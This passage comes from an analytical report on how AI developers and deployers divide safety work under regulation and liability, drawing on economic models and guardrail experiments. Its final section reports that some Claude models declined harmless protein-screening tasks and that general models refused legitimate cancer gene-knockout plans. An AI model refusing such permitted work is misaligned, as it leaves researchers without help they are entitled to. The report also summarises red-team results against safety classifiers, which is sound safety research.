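A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. With these numbers, a floor below 0.375 has no effect, but the developer stops contributing once the floor is above that level. A floor of 0.38 therefore reduces safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food inspection. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

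Letting the firms renegotiate their shares does not necessarily help. In one of the paper's proofs, the regulator announces the 0.49 floor and the firms then choose the split that maximises their combined gain. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, but the deployer still raises safety only to the floor of 0.49.

In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues let firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that if costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both qualities without regulation, some floor on the deployer will backfire, but a floor on the developer alone will not. When the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, Yildirim (2026) reported it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. That headline is broader than the result, because the danger comes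 from a floor that is weak and falls mainly on deployers.

### Floors for both firms

The same model has a more encouraging result. Suppose the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each firm then contributes 0.5. Safety doubles, and each firm's gain rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The table compares this with other floors, keeping the equal split of revenue:

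| Floor | Developer contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Restricting two firms can make both richer because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue it creates, so each stops too early. Tsoy's developer has the same problem. The two firms could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would earn more by going back to 0.25, so the developer does not rely on the promise. Floors on both firms make the promise binding, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

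A strict floor on the deployer alone also brings safety to 1, so such a floor backfires only when it is weak. But the developer then contributes just enough to keep the deployer in the market and takes the whole gain. The combined gain is also smaller, at 0.41 instead of 0.50, because each firm's costs rise with the square of its effort, which makes an uneven division of the same work more expensive.

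Laufer argues that policymakers should ask what each party needs to contribute, rather than which single party is best placed to prevent harm. This challenges the search for a cheapest cost avoider. His argument holds in his model, where each firm's first units of work are cheap and its later ones expensive. Tsoy assumes constant unit costs, and in that case it can be cheapest for the developer to do everything. Whether there is a single cheapest avoider therefore depends on how quickly each firm's costs rise, which cannot be determined from either model.

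### Why the models disagree about backfiring

Tsoy finds that floors never reduce safety, whether they apply to the developer or to the deployers. Tsoy says Laufer and colleagues reached a different result because they simplified the cost functions and did not model competition and bargaining directly. How the developer is paid seems to matter most.

In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up any shortfall from their target with or without a rule, so a floor below the target gives the developer no new opportunity. A floor above the target gives the developer a reason to do more, because the agencies must now do extra work that they would pay to avoid. In the example with a target of 20, a floor of 30 leads the developer to raise its work from 464 units to 625, and each agency adds 5.

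In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets the same share of revenue however much work it leaves to the deployer. Changing this feature alone removes the backfiring from their example. Suppose costs stay the same, but the firms negotiate a flat fee after the developer has done its work, splitting the deployer's profit equally. The deployer keeps all the extra revenue from its effort, so it adds 0.5. The developer contributes 0.25, and safety is 0.75. A floor of 0.74 on the deployer changes nothing, because a developer that did less would leave the deployer with higher costs and receive a lower fee. A floor of 1 raises the developer's contribution to about 0.33.

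The risk of backfiring in a real market therefore depends on whether a developer earns less when it leaves more work to its customers. A customer that negotiates its own contract can insist on a lower price for a model that needs more checking. One that has to accept standard terms may still be able to switch to another developer. Backfiring seems most likely where customers can neither negotiate nor switch.

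More competition among developers could help in this respect, but it can also reduce how much each developer invests in safety. Tsoy argues that additional developers would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, which can be true only if each developer keeps the same number of customers. If four developers split the 100 agencies equally, each has 25, and the jointly optimal investment for each developer falls from 2,500 units to about 156. The smaller investment is worth 12.5 units to each agency instead of 50.

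### Assumptions behind the results

Both models treat safety as a single quantity to which each firm adds. This suits a filter that either firm could install, but not joint precautions such as the developer's flags and the clinician's review in the missing allergy example. If the developer did less there, the deployer's work would be less effective, and the deployer could not make up for the loss simply by doing more. The models also assume that a deployer never undoes the developer's work, but Laufer and colleagues note that further training for performance can weaken a model's safeguards.

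The two models also don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. So in Tsoy's example, the 25 units that each agency repeats count as pure waste, even if the agency's own checks would catch faults that the developer's training misses.

The two papers make different assumptions about how safety affects a model's usefulness. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, because it only helps the model find the best balance between safety and usefulness. This excludes safeguards that cause many false refusals. The revised model of Laufer and colleagues allows investment in safety to make performance more expensive. Their proof that floors can benefit both firms requires that safety and performance do not affect each other's costs too strongly.

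Tsoy's analysis centres on competition among deployers, which Laufer and colleagues leave for later work. Its main results assume identical firms that compete with one another and an AI model that gives them only a modest cost advantage. In practice, a developer's customers may include clinics and shops, which do not compete with each other. Tsoy also extends the analysis to deployers with different costs and finds similar behaviour, though the formulas are harder to interpret.

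Accident victims have only a small place in either model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety matters because buyers pay for it, so "both better off" refers to the two firms and leaves out, for example, a patient who never chose the clinic's software. In Tsoy's model, deployers bear accident costs, but the main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. In an appendix that includes this harm, more safety investment is still not always justified. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and each sale carries some risk that training cannot remove. If that remaining risk is small, counting the harm does justify more investment.

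Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume that no firm sells a product below its floor. A regulator would need a reliable way to measure the safety of a model and every product built on it. If enforcement fails, regulation could make products less safe. In the example with the 0.49 floor, suppose the developer contributes nothing because it expects the deployer to comply, but the deployer evades the rule and adds only the 0.25 it prefers. Safety is then 0.25, half of what it would be without regulation.

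Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers frequent, lower-impact errors, such as bad advice about a booking, that become steadily rarer as training data grow. There is no reason to expect the same smooth relationship for rare disasters, so neither the figure of 2,500 nor the finding that floors do not backfire should be applied to them.

### Floors are different from liability

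A safety floor sets how safe a firm's product must be, whether or not anyone gets hurt, while liability makes a firm pay when someone does. Laufer writes that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. The backfiring result therefore does not prove that deployer liability makes products less safe.

Strict liability has a different effect in the same numerical example. Suppose the deployer must pay for accidents, and each unit of safety reduces its expected bill by 0.2. The deployer then adds 0.35 instead of 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the developer does, so the developer cannot shift work onto it and still contributes 0.25. Safety rises to 0.60, provided the bill is not so large that the deployer leaves the market.

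Negligence is closer to a floor, because a deployer that meets the required standard of care owes no damages. If a court judged care by the safety of the finished product and set the standard at 0.49, a deployer facing large enough damages would do whatever was needed to reach it. The developer could then free-ride as it does under regulation.

Tsoy extends the model to make the developer liable too. In this version, the developer charges by the token, and the firms bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee, because the developer now has a stake in that work. If the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, nobody's profit or safety investment changes, because the developer raises its fees by enough to recover the cost.

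When the two firms become liable for losses that neither previously paid for, accidents cost them more, which encourages investment in safety. But the business also becomes less profitable, so they sell less and have less reason to invest. Suppose the new liability adds 50% to the accident costs that training can reduce. In Tsoy's formula, the deployers' target still rises unless the accidents that training cannot prevent cost more than a third of the margin (the most a customer would pay minus the cost of supplying the product).

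Neither change solves the developer's underinvestment. As long as the deployers still do some safety work, the developer's choice depends on how much work it saves them and what share of the saving it can collect, not on the cost of an accident. In the example with token fees, the developer would stay at about 360 units even if it became liable, and any extra safety would come from the agencies. A minimum safety requirement for the developer or a subsidy would shift work from deployers to the developer, but in this model liability would not.

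That conclusion depends heavily on the firms' ability to bargain, which Li, Faure and Havu doubt for AI supply chains. It also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. If a small deployer could not pay for a serious accident, shifting liability to a developer that can pay creates a cost neither firm faced before. The developer then has a reason to make sure somebody prevents the accident.

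## Theory: who pays for new safety technology over time

In the previous section's models, firms choose how much safety work to do at a known cost. But some of the precautions that matter most for AI do not exist yet, and someone has to pay for the research to develop them. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests too little because fee bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. Liability rules can also lead to underinvestment, because a firm that will not have to pay for an accident saves nothing by inventing a way to prevent it.

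### Why negligence gives little reward for invention

Courts judging negligence can expect a firm to use technology that already exists, but they would not hold it liable for failing to invent that technology. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboat owners had to pay for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings.

Suppose a model's omissions cause losses of $10 million a year, although its developer takes every precaution that a court would now expect. Research costing $15 million would halve those losses for the next ten years, saving $50 million. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for these accidents, so the research would not reduce its damages. Success might even leave it worse off, because courts could then expect its later models to include the new method. Under strict liability, the developer would pay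 for the losses, so it would save the $50 million itself and would fund the research.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, doubt that courts could solve this by demanding more research. A court would have to know how far safety technology should have advanced, and manufacturers know much more about the costs and benefits than courts do. Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, finds a similar gap in product liability, which generally requires a defect. Some accidents happen when a product works as designed but in a situation its designers did not foresee. More research might have prevented them, but the law does not treat a lack of research as a defect.

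In *Car accidents in the age of robots*, De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) model a market in which human drivers share the road with autonomous cars. They find that strict liability leads to more efficient research spending than negligence does.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law can cover more than its critics think. A court can ask whether a developer should have released a model at all, as courts have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that expects this question has a reason to do more research before release. But the argument helps only with models whose risks outweigh their benefits. The clinic's summary tool may be worth having despite its omissions. If the developer acted reasonably in releasing it, the developer still pays nothing for the harm that remains.

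### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra and colleagues propose a rule that they call manufacturer residual liability. It applies to robots with a human operator, such as a surgical robot that cuts out healthy tissue because it mistakes it for a tumour. The operator is careless if he uses the robot on the wrong patient, skips its maintenance or ignores its alerts. The rule allocates the loss like this:

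| | Operator careless | Operator careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim careless** | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule | Victim |
| **Victim careful** | Operator | Manufacturer |

Operators and victims have a reason to take due care because they don't bear the loss if they do. The manufacturer pays for accidents that happen despite their care, whether or not its product was defective. Research that makes such accidents rarer therefore reduces what the manufacturer pays.

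Guerra and colleagues write the social cost, leaving aside the benefits of using robots, as

(*wz*/*r*)*pL* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*

Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, and *z* is how much the victim does the activity that exposes him to it. The operator spends *x* on care per unit of activity, and the victim spends *y*. An accident causes a loss of *L*, and its probability *p* depends on *x* and *y*. The manufacturer spends *r* on research, which then scales that probability down.

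The cost of care rises with activity. For example, a surgeon who operates twice as often has to check the robot twice as often. Research is a durable precaution, so its cost does not rise with activity. The expected accident loss is divided by the amount of research, *r*, so doubling *r* halves the loss.

To find the best amount of research, hold care and activity fixed. Another dollar of research reduces expected losses by *wzpL*/*r*², so research is worth increasing until this equals one dollar:

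*wzpL* / *r*² = 1, which gives *r* = √(*wzpL*)

The expected loss that remains is *wzpL*/*r*, which also equals √(*wzpL*). If use of the robot grows 100 times, research and remaining losses each grow only 10 times, so their combined cost per use falls to a tenth. For example, with money in thousands of dollars and *zpL* equal to 1:

| Uses | Research | Expected accident losses | Research and losses per use |
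|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 |

The operator's own care does not become cheaper per use in this calculation. The exact figures depend on the assumption that doubling research halves losses. If it took four times the research to halve losses, a 100-fold increase in use would justify about 22 times as much research, and the research cost per use would fall to about a fifth of its earlier level. Guerra and colleagues chose their formula for convenience and say that their qualitative results hold for more general formulas.

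### One manufacturer or two

The model's main limitation when applied to AI is that it treats the manufacturer as a single firm. In the clinic example, the clinic is the operator and the patient is the victim, but "the manufacturer" includes both the software supplier and the model developer. Guerra and colleagues leave the division of liability between such firms to later research, so their rule would relieve a careful clinic of the loss but not determine whether the supplier or the developer should pay.

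Under the formula, the total cost is lower when the developer does the research, if both could do the same research. Suppose 100 suppliers each account for 10,000 of the million uses in the table. If each did its own research, each would spend $100,000 and face another $100,000 in losses, for a total of $20 million. If the developer did the research for all of them, the total would be $2 million. The developer's research may suit each product less well, which is Tsoy's problem of transferability. But in this example, the two arrangements would cost the same only if a dollar of the developer's research were one-hundredth as effective as a dollar of a supplier's. This comparison does not apply to precautions that only the supplier can take, such as changing the screen a doctor sees.

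Residual liability also leads careful operators to use the robot too much, because they pay nothing for accidents. Guerra and colleagues would correct this with a fee for each use equal to the expected liability it creates. In the table, the fee would be $10 at the lower volume and $1 at the higher one. AI developers that charge by the token already measure use, which such a fee would require.

Another reason to hold the manufacturer liable instead of the operator is that use is easier to observe than safety. A liable manufacturer can charge the operator for the cost of each additional use, but if the operator were liable, it would find it harder to reward the manufacturer for a safer algorithm.

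Guerra and colleagues expect competition to make the safest robots the cheapest, since makers of dangerous robots pay more in liability. But they assume that competition pushes the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit, and a manufacturer charging that price would never recover its research costs. In practice it needs some market power, which causes other problems. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, study a robot manufacturer with a monopoly and find that it may do too much or too little research under every combination of negligence and strict liability they consider.

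### When checking matters more than accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) separates the developer from the AI's operator, whom this report calls a deployer. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform surgery, who buys a recommendation from an AI system and can check it before acting. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable. Customers know the baseline reliability of current technology but cannot see how much the developer has added to it.

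If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth the cost, because it bears the full cost of a mistake. But the developer invests nothing, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the operator has less reason to check because the developer will pay for the harm.

The values behind one of the paper's graphs illustrate this conflict. An operation is worth 4 to the expert but has a 30% chance of going wrong, which would cost the patient 20 and the expert 4 in lost reputation. Without further information, the expert should not perform it. The system may recommend the operation, but it sometimes hallucinates, and a hallucinated recommendation is right only half the time. Checking costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations. In the table, reliability is the chance that the system is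 not hallucinating, and joint gain is what the developer and the expert together earn after paying for any harm.

| Baseline reliability | Who is liable | Expert checks? | Final reliability | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Operator | Yes | 40% | 0.81 |
| 40% | Developer | No | 55% | 0.60 |
| 80% | Operator | Yes | 80% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Operator | No | 90% | 2.36 |
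| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 2.60 |

At a baseline of 40%, checking is worth more than the developer's improvement, so operator liability does better. Above about 65%, developer liability does better. Above about 89%, even a liable expert stops checking, so operator liability leads to neither checking nor investment.

De Chiara and colleagues prove that, for activities too risky to undertake without the AI's advice, operator liability can do better only if it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability always does better once the baseline is high enough. For activities that would be worthwhile even without the AI, developer liability does better at any baseline. The best liability rule can therefore change as the technology improves. It may also differ between tasks, since a model that rarely hallucinates when summarising notes may do so often when suggesting a diagnosis.

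Better technology can temporarily lower the joint gain. Suppose we change the example so that the expert's reputational loss from a failed operation is 20 instead of 4, and improving reliability costs ten times as much. If the developer is liable, the expert still checks at a baseline of 83% to protect its reputation, but it stops checking at 84%, and the joint gain falls from 2.06 to 1.76. Making the operator liable at that point would restore the checking and raise the gain to 2.09, but by a baseline of 95% developer liability is slightly better again. A legislator may therefore need to switch between operator and developer liability more than once.

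De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked. This rule further narrows the case for operator liability, but it can lead to too much checking, because an operator may check only to avoid liability. It also requires proof that the operator checked. Once systems are reliable enough that nobody checks them, the developer is never liable and stops investing.

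Manufacturer residual liability could in principle avoid that last problem, because it requires less care from operators as robots become safer. An expert who reasonably skipped a pointless check would not be careless, and the developer would still be liable. But courts would have to recognise when a check had become pointless.

### Adopting new technology and remembering to use it

A safer technology reduces harm only if people use it. In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) study adoption when courts cannot verify its cost. Courts then do not know who should have adopted the technology, so they cannot simply find everyone who failed to adopt it negligent. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni propose adjusting the standard of care up or down, depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm. In a draft of the paper (2013), they recommend strict liability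 where the injurer can adopt a technology that reduces harm, and negligence where the victim can.

The draft also recommends judging care mainly by how safe the result is rather than how much a party spends. Suppose courts expect suppliers of clinical software to spend $50,000 on human review, and one supplier finds a tool that gives the same protection for $20,000. The supplier saves $30,000 by switching if courts look at safety, but gains nothing if they look at spending. A rule that always required a human reviewer, whatever the error rate, would likewise discourage suppliers from looking for anything better.

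Another problem is that old versions can stay in use long after a safer one appears. Guerra and colleagues expect residual liability to encourage manufacturers to offer free upgrades or to lease robots instead of selling them. When a manufacturer has gone out of business, they suggest treating the use of its obsolete robots as negligence in itself, or having inspectors withdraw the robots' certification. An AI developer can replace a model for every customer at once if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has released the model for download.

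New technology can also create new ways to be careless. The legal scholar Mark Grady developed this idea in the 1980s, and *Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter 2010) turns it into a formal model. A dialysis machine is a durable precaution, but nurses have to connect it correctly, test it and monitor the patient every time. If somebody forgets a step, the patient may die and the hospital may be liable, whereas before the machine existed the patient would have died of kidney failure.

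De Mot and Depoorter add the cost of remembering. In their example, a nurse has to check a machine 500 times a year. Each check costs $100, and a missed check has a 2% chance of causing harm, which they value at $100,000 in their arithmetic. Training that costs $5,000 makes the nurse remember 99% of the time, while perfect memory requires $25,000 of training. The total expected cost is $64,500 with the $5,000 training and $75,000 with the $25,000 training. The cheaper training is the sensible choice, even though the nurse will miss about five checks a year. Courts would treat any miss that caused harm as negligence, because ordinary forgetfulness is not a legal excuse.

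Fear of lawsuits can make this worse. A doctor who checks one machine every ten minutes to avoid being sued may find it harder to remember to check another. The same could happen to clinicians whose AI tools all prompt them to confirm doubtful passages.

Lapses also weaken the incentive that residual liability gives manufacturers to do research. If courts treat every missed check as negligence, the operator pays for the resulting accidents and the manufacturer pays nothing. The manufacturer then gains little from designing a machine that needs fewer checks, although such a machine might be the best solution. Cooter and Porat argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that a lapse is not necessarily negligent, since reasonable people lapse from time to time. If courts accepted this, the residual rule would make the manufacturer liable for accidents caused by reasonable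 lapses, giving it a reason to prevent them.

### If customers can pay and can see what they buy

In a 2005 article, the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argue for holding users liable instead. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the article's main result is that making users solely liable gives users and manufacturers the right incentives if users can pay for all the harm they cause and can see how much a manufacturer has invested in safety. Liable users will pay more for a safer product because they expect fewer claims against them, so the manufacturer profits from improving it. If users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

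Guerra and colleagues reply that robot buyers are unlikely to be willing to pay for safety or able to observe it. The first objection applies only under their own rule, where a careful operator owes no damages and so has no reason to pay for safety. Users in Hay and Spier's model are liable, which gives them a reason to pay. The second objection is stronger, because the dangers of a complex algorithm may appear only after long use, and even its maker may not know of them when selling it.

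When De Chiara and colleagues assume that customers can observe the developer's investment, they reach the same result as Hay and Spier. Operator liability then produces the right amount of both checking and research, so the choice between the two rules depends largely on what customers can learn about a model before they buy it. Independent testing could strengthen the case for operator liability if it measures safety in the customer's own use. A large hospital group might run such tests itself, but a small clinic probably could not and might also be unable to pay for a serious accident.

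### Liability and the search for risks

Ramakrishnan raises an objection to any form of developer liability. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that a plaintiff can use. The evidence may help prove that the model caused an injury. It may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes the developer to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators often require them to test and report. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, because so much of the expertise is inside those companies.

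Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because evidence of carelessness can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Proof that the model caused the harm also becomes more damaging, because the developer can no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model for anyone to download. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to trace the attack to a downloaded model than to one on the developer's servers, where use can be recorded. Liability can therefore encourage developers to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, a court could at least count that choice against the developer.

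Records that a manufacturer keeps to prove an operator's carelessness could also show that its robot was at fault. This complicates the prediction by Guerra and colleagues that liable manufacturers will record how people use their robots. More generally, residual liability encourages research that prevents future accidents but discourages research that documents past ones, even though developers often need to understand past accidents to prevent new ones.

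Very large harms weaken liability in another way. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes, and without any of them the risk is 2%:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected damages the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
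| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme has by far the lowest total cost to society. But under strict liability, the developer prefers the basic one, which costs it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a strong incentive to do more, because a careful developer may owe nothing. That is true if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer's total cost would then be $50 million. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

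Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislators to penalize developers that remain ignorant of the risks they create. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable. These penalties apply only if someone traces the harm to the developer and wins in court, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough. The article therefore calls for a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, with independent experts or officials empowered to check the work. Such a duty could bind even a developer that would be bankrupt after an accident and unable to pay damages.

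## Experiments: what shared and tailored safeguards cost and catch

The economic models require figures for how much harm a safeguard stops, how many legitimate requests it blocks and what it costs. Controlled tests supply some of these figures. Most of the tests concern guardrails, which are programs that check the text going into or out of a model.

### How one shared safeguard became cheaper

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for Constitutional Classifiers, a shared safeguard that detects requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules in plain language, generates artificial conversations from them, and trains the classifiers on those conversations. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled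 chemicals. The classifiers screen all traffic to the model they protect, so a deployer gets the protection without building anything.

The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%.

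*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four designs. The "last generation" design uses one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The second design replaces them with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt, because a reply can look harmless on its own. It caught more attacks than the first design but needed 50% more computing.

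The third design is a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, so the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large one on everything. The cascade can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

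In the production design, the first stage adds almost no computation. While a model writes an answer, it computes millions of internal values that it would normally discard. A probe applies a simple formula to these values to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage.

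| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The first column compares each design's cost with that of the previous generation, not with the cost of running Claude. Anthropic estimates that the production design adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on computing would pay about $10 million for screening, compared with $237 million for the 2025 version.

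This is good evidence that a developer's research can make a shared safeguard much cheaper. The research is a durable precaution that saves money on every later conversation. But part of the saving came from ordinary engineering. Moving the larger classifier to a newer model and running it more efficiently cut its cost threefold, before any savings from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what the research cost, so its return is unknown.

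The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production design and found one serious vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, they would have found about four on average, but more than a tenth of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the test questions and the testers' rewards. The results make it unlikely that the cheaper design is much worse than the cascade, but they don't establish that it is better.

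Most of the fall in refusals came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a drop of 87%, but the last-generation design in the new comparison already refused only 0.073%. The production design refuses slightly more than the cascade but uses about an eighth of the computing.

The probe is the cheapest safeguard, but building it requires access to the model's internal values. A deployer that rents the model over the internet never receives those values, so the clinic's supplier could buy a separate classifier but could not build a probe, however much it spent. A deployer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers could build one.

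Cunningham and colleagues also measured how closely different classifiers agreed on about 7,000 attempted attacks. The probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This fits the earlier point that a second safeguard is worth more when it makes different mistakes from the first, although the experiment did not include human reviewers.

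Weapons are in one respect an easy case for a shared safeguard, because hardly any deployer needs its product to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer can therefore apply the same rule everywhere. A uniform rule is much harder to apply to summaries that leave out an allergy or chatbots that recommend a stock.

### Who bears the false refusals

Even when the average refusal rate is only 0.05%, a few users may be refused much more often. As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of requests come from laboratories and that all the refusals fall on them. Those laboratories would have 10% of their requests refused, and no one else would have any refused. Cunningham and colleagues found a hint of this problem when the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

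*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether general models could screen proteins for danger. Three Claude models were given 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were toxins chosen as safe stand-ins for more dangerous agents and 362 were harmless. The models had to answer "allow", "flag" or "refuse" for each sequence, but sometimes they declined to do the task. Claude Sonnet 5 declined for 136 of the harmless sequences (37.6%), and Claude Opus 4.8 declined for 24 (6.6%).

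The table also shows the results when a refusal to do the task counts as a warning. The last row shows a classifier built for proteins, with its threshold set to match Opus's false alarm rate.

| | Declined, harmless | Declined, toxin | Stopped in any way, harmless | Stopped in any way, toxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.3% | 8.0% | 83.0% |
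| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% | 37.6% | 83.2% |
| Specialised classifier | – | – | 8.0% | 98.8% |

Sonnet stopped almost exactly the same share of toxins as Opus but nearly five times as many harmless sequences, so most of its false refusals on this task did not improve detection. Haiku allowed every toxin. All three models come from one developer, so a deployer's choice of model may affect how many false refusals it gets as much as its choice of developer does.

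These figures do not mean that a legitimate biologist would have 37.6% of her requests refused. The researchers asked the models to act as security screeners, and a biologist is more likely to ask for help with an experiment or a protein's structure. The harmless sequences were a comparison group for toxins, not a sample of what laboratories work on. The researchers also told the models nothing about who was asking, so the test cannot show whether proof of a university post would have helped.

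The refusal rates are not stable either. In another run on 200 of the same sequences, Opus declined for 18 of 100 harmless ones and Sonnet for 37. Ali and colleagues warn that identical queries do not always get the same answer and that developers can change hosted models at any time. It is also unclear whether the refusals came from the models or from filters around them. In an earlier test, the provider's filter had blocked the Opus requests entirely. The figures therefore can't be attributed to the Constitutional Classifiers.

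In a smaller comparison that comes closer to a specialist's work, Ali and colleagues report that a leading general model refused two of five legitimate research plans. Both refused plans involved switching off a gene to study cancer. Five plans are far too few to estimate a reliable refusal rate, but such refusals do hinder a laboratory's work.

The specialised classifier did much better than the general models, at least on proteins. It caught 72% of the toxins at a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. The uncertainty is wide, from 43% to 89%, because only four harmless sequences set the threshold. The classifier also had an advantage because it had trained on 1,556 other proteins sorted into the same two groups.

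A tailored safeguard can also look better than it is. BioFirewall, which screens genome-editing plans, refused none of 288 legitimate ones. If the plans were independent, the true refusal rate would probably be below about 1%. But 280 of them were the same plan with different gene names, and all 288 came from three templates. If only the templates count as independent, that upper bound rises to 63%. Ali and colleagues report both bounds, which most tests of guardrails don't do.

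### General guardrails in specialised fields

The opposite failure occurs in finance, where general safeguards miss harm specific to the sector. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the data company Bloomberg, tested four general guardrails on 10,400 inputs written by people with backgrounds in finance, engineering and security who were trying to make financial AI systems misbehave. Trained annotators judged 5,898 of these unsafe under a list of risks drawn up for financial firms, such as leaking confidential information or suggesting a way to manipulate a share price. The researchers also ran 649 ordinary business questions through the guardrails to measure false alarms.

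They tested each guardrail twice, first as its maker supplied it and then with the financial risks added to its instructions.

| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, as supplied | False alarms, as supplied | Unsafe inputs caught, financial risks added | False alarms, financial risks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
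| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

As supplied, the guardrails missed at least 78% of the unsafe inputs. Adding the financial risks to their instructions hardly helped, except with ShieldGemma, which then blocked a third of ordinary business questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that training tied the guardrails to their original lists of risks, even when their instructions changed.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in what counts as unsafe. The financial list includes questions that are merely off topic, which no general guardrail is designed to stop. It also includes advice on whether to buy a particular share. A widely used general standard allows financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but a regulated firm may not be able to. Which rule applies depends on the firm, so the developer couldn't settle it by doing more research.

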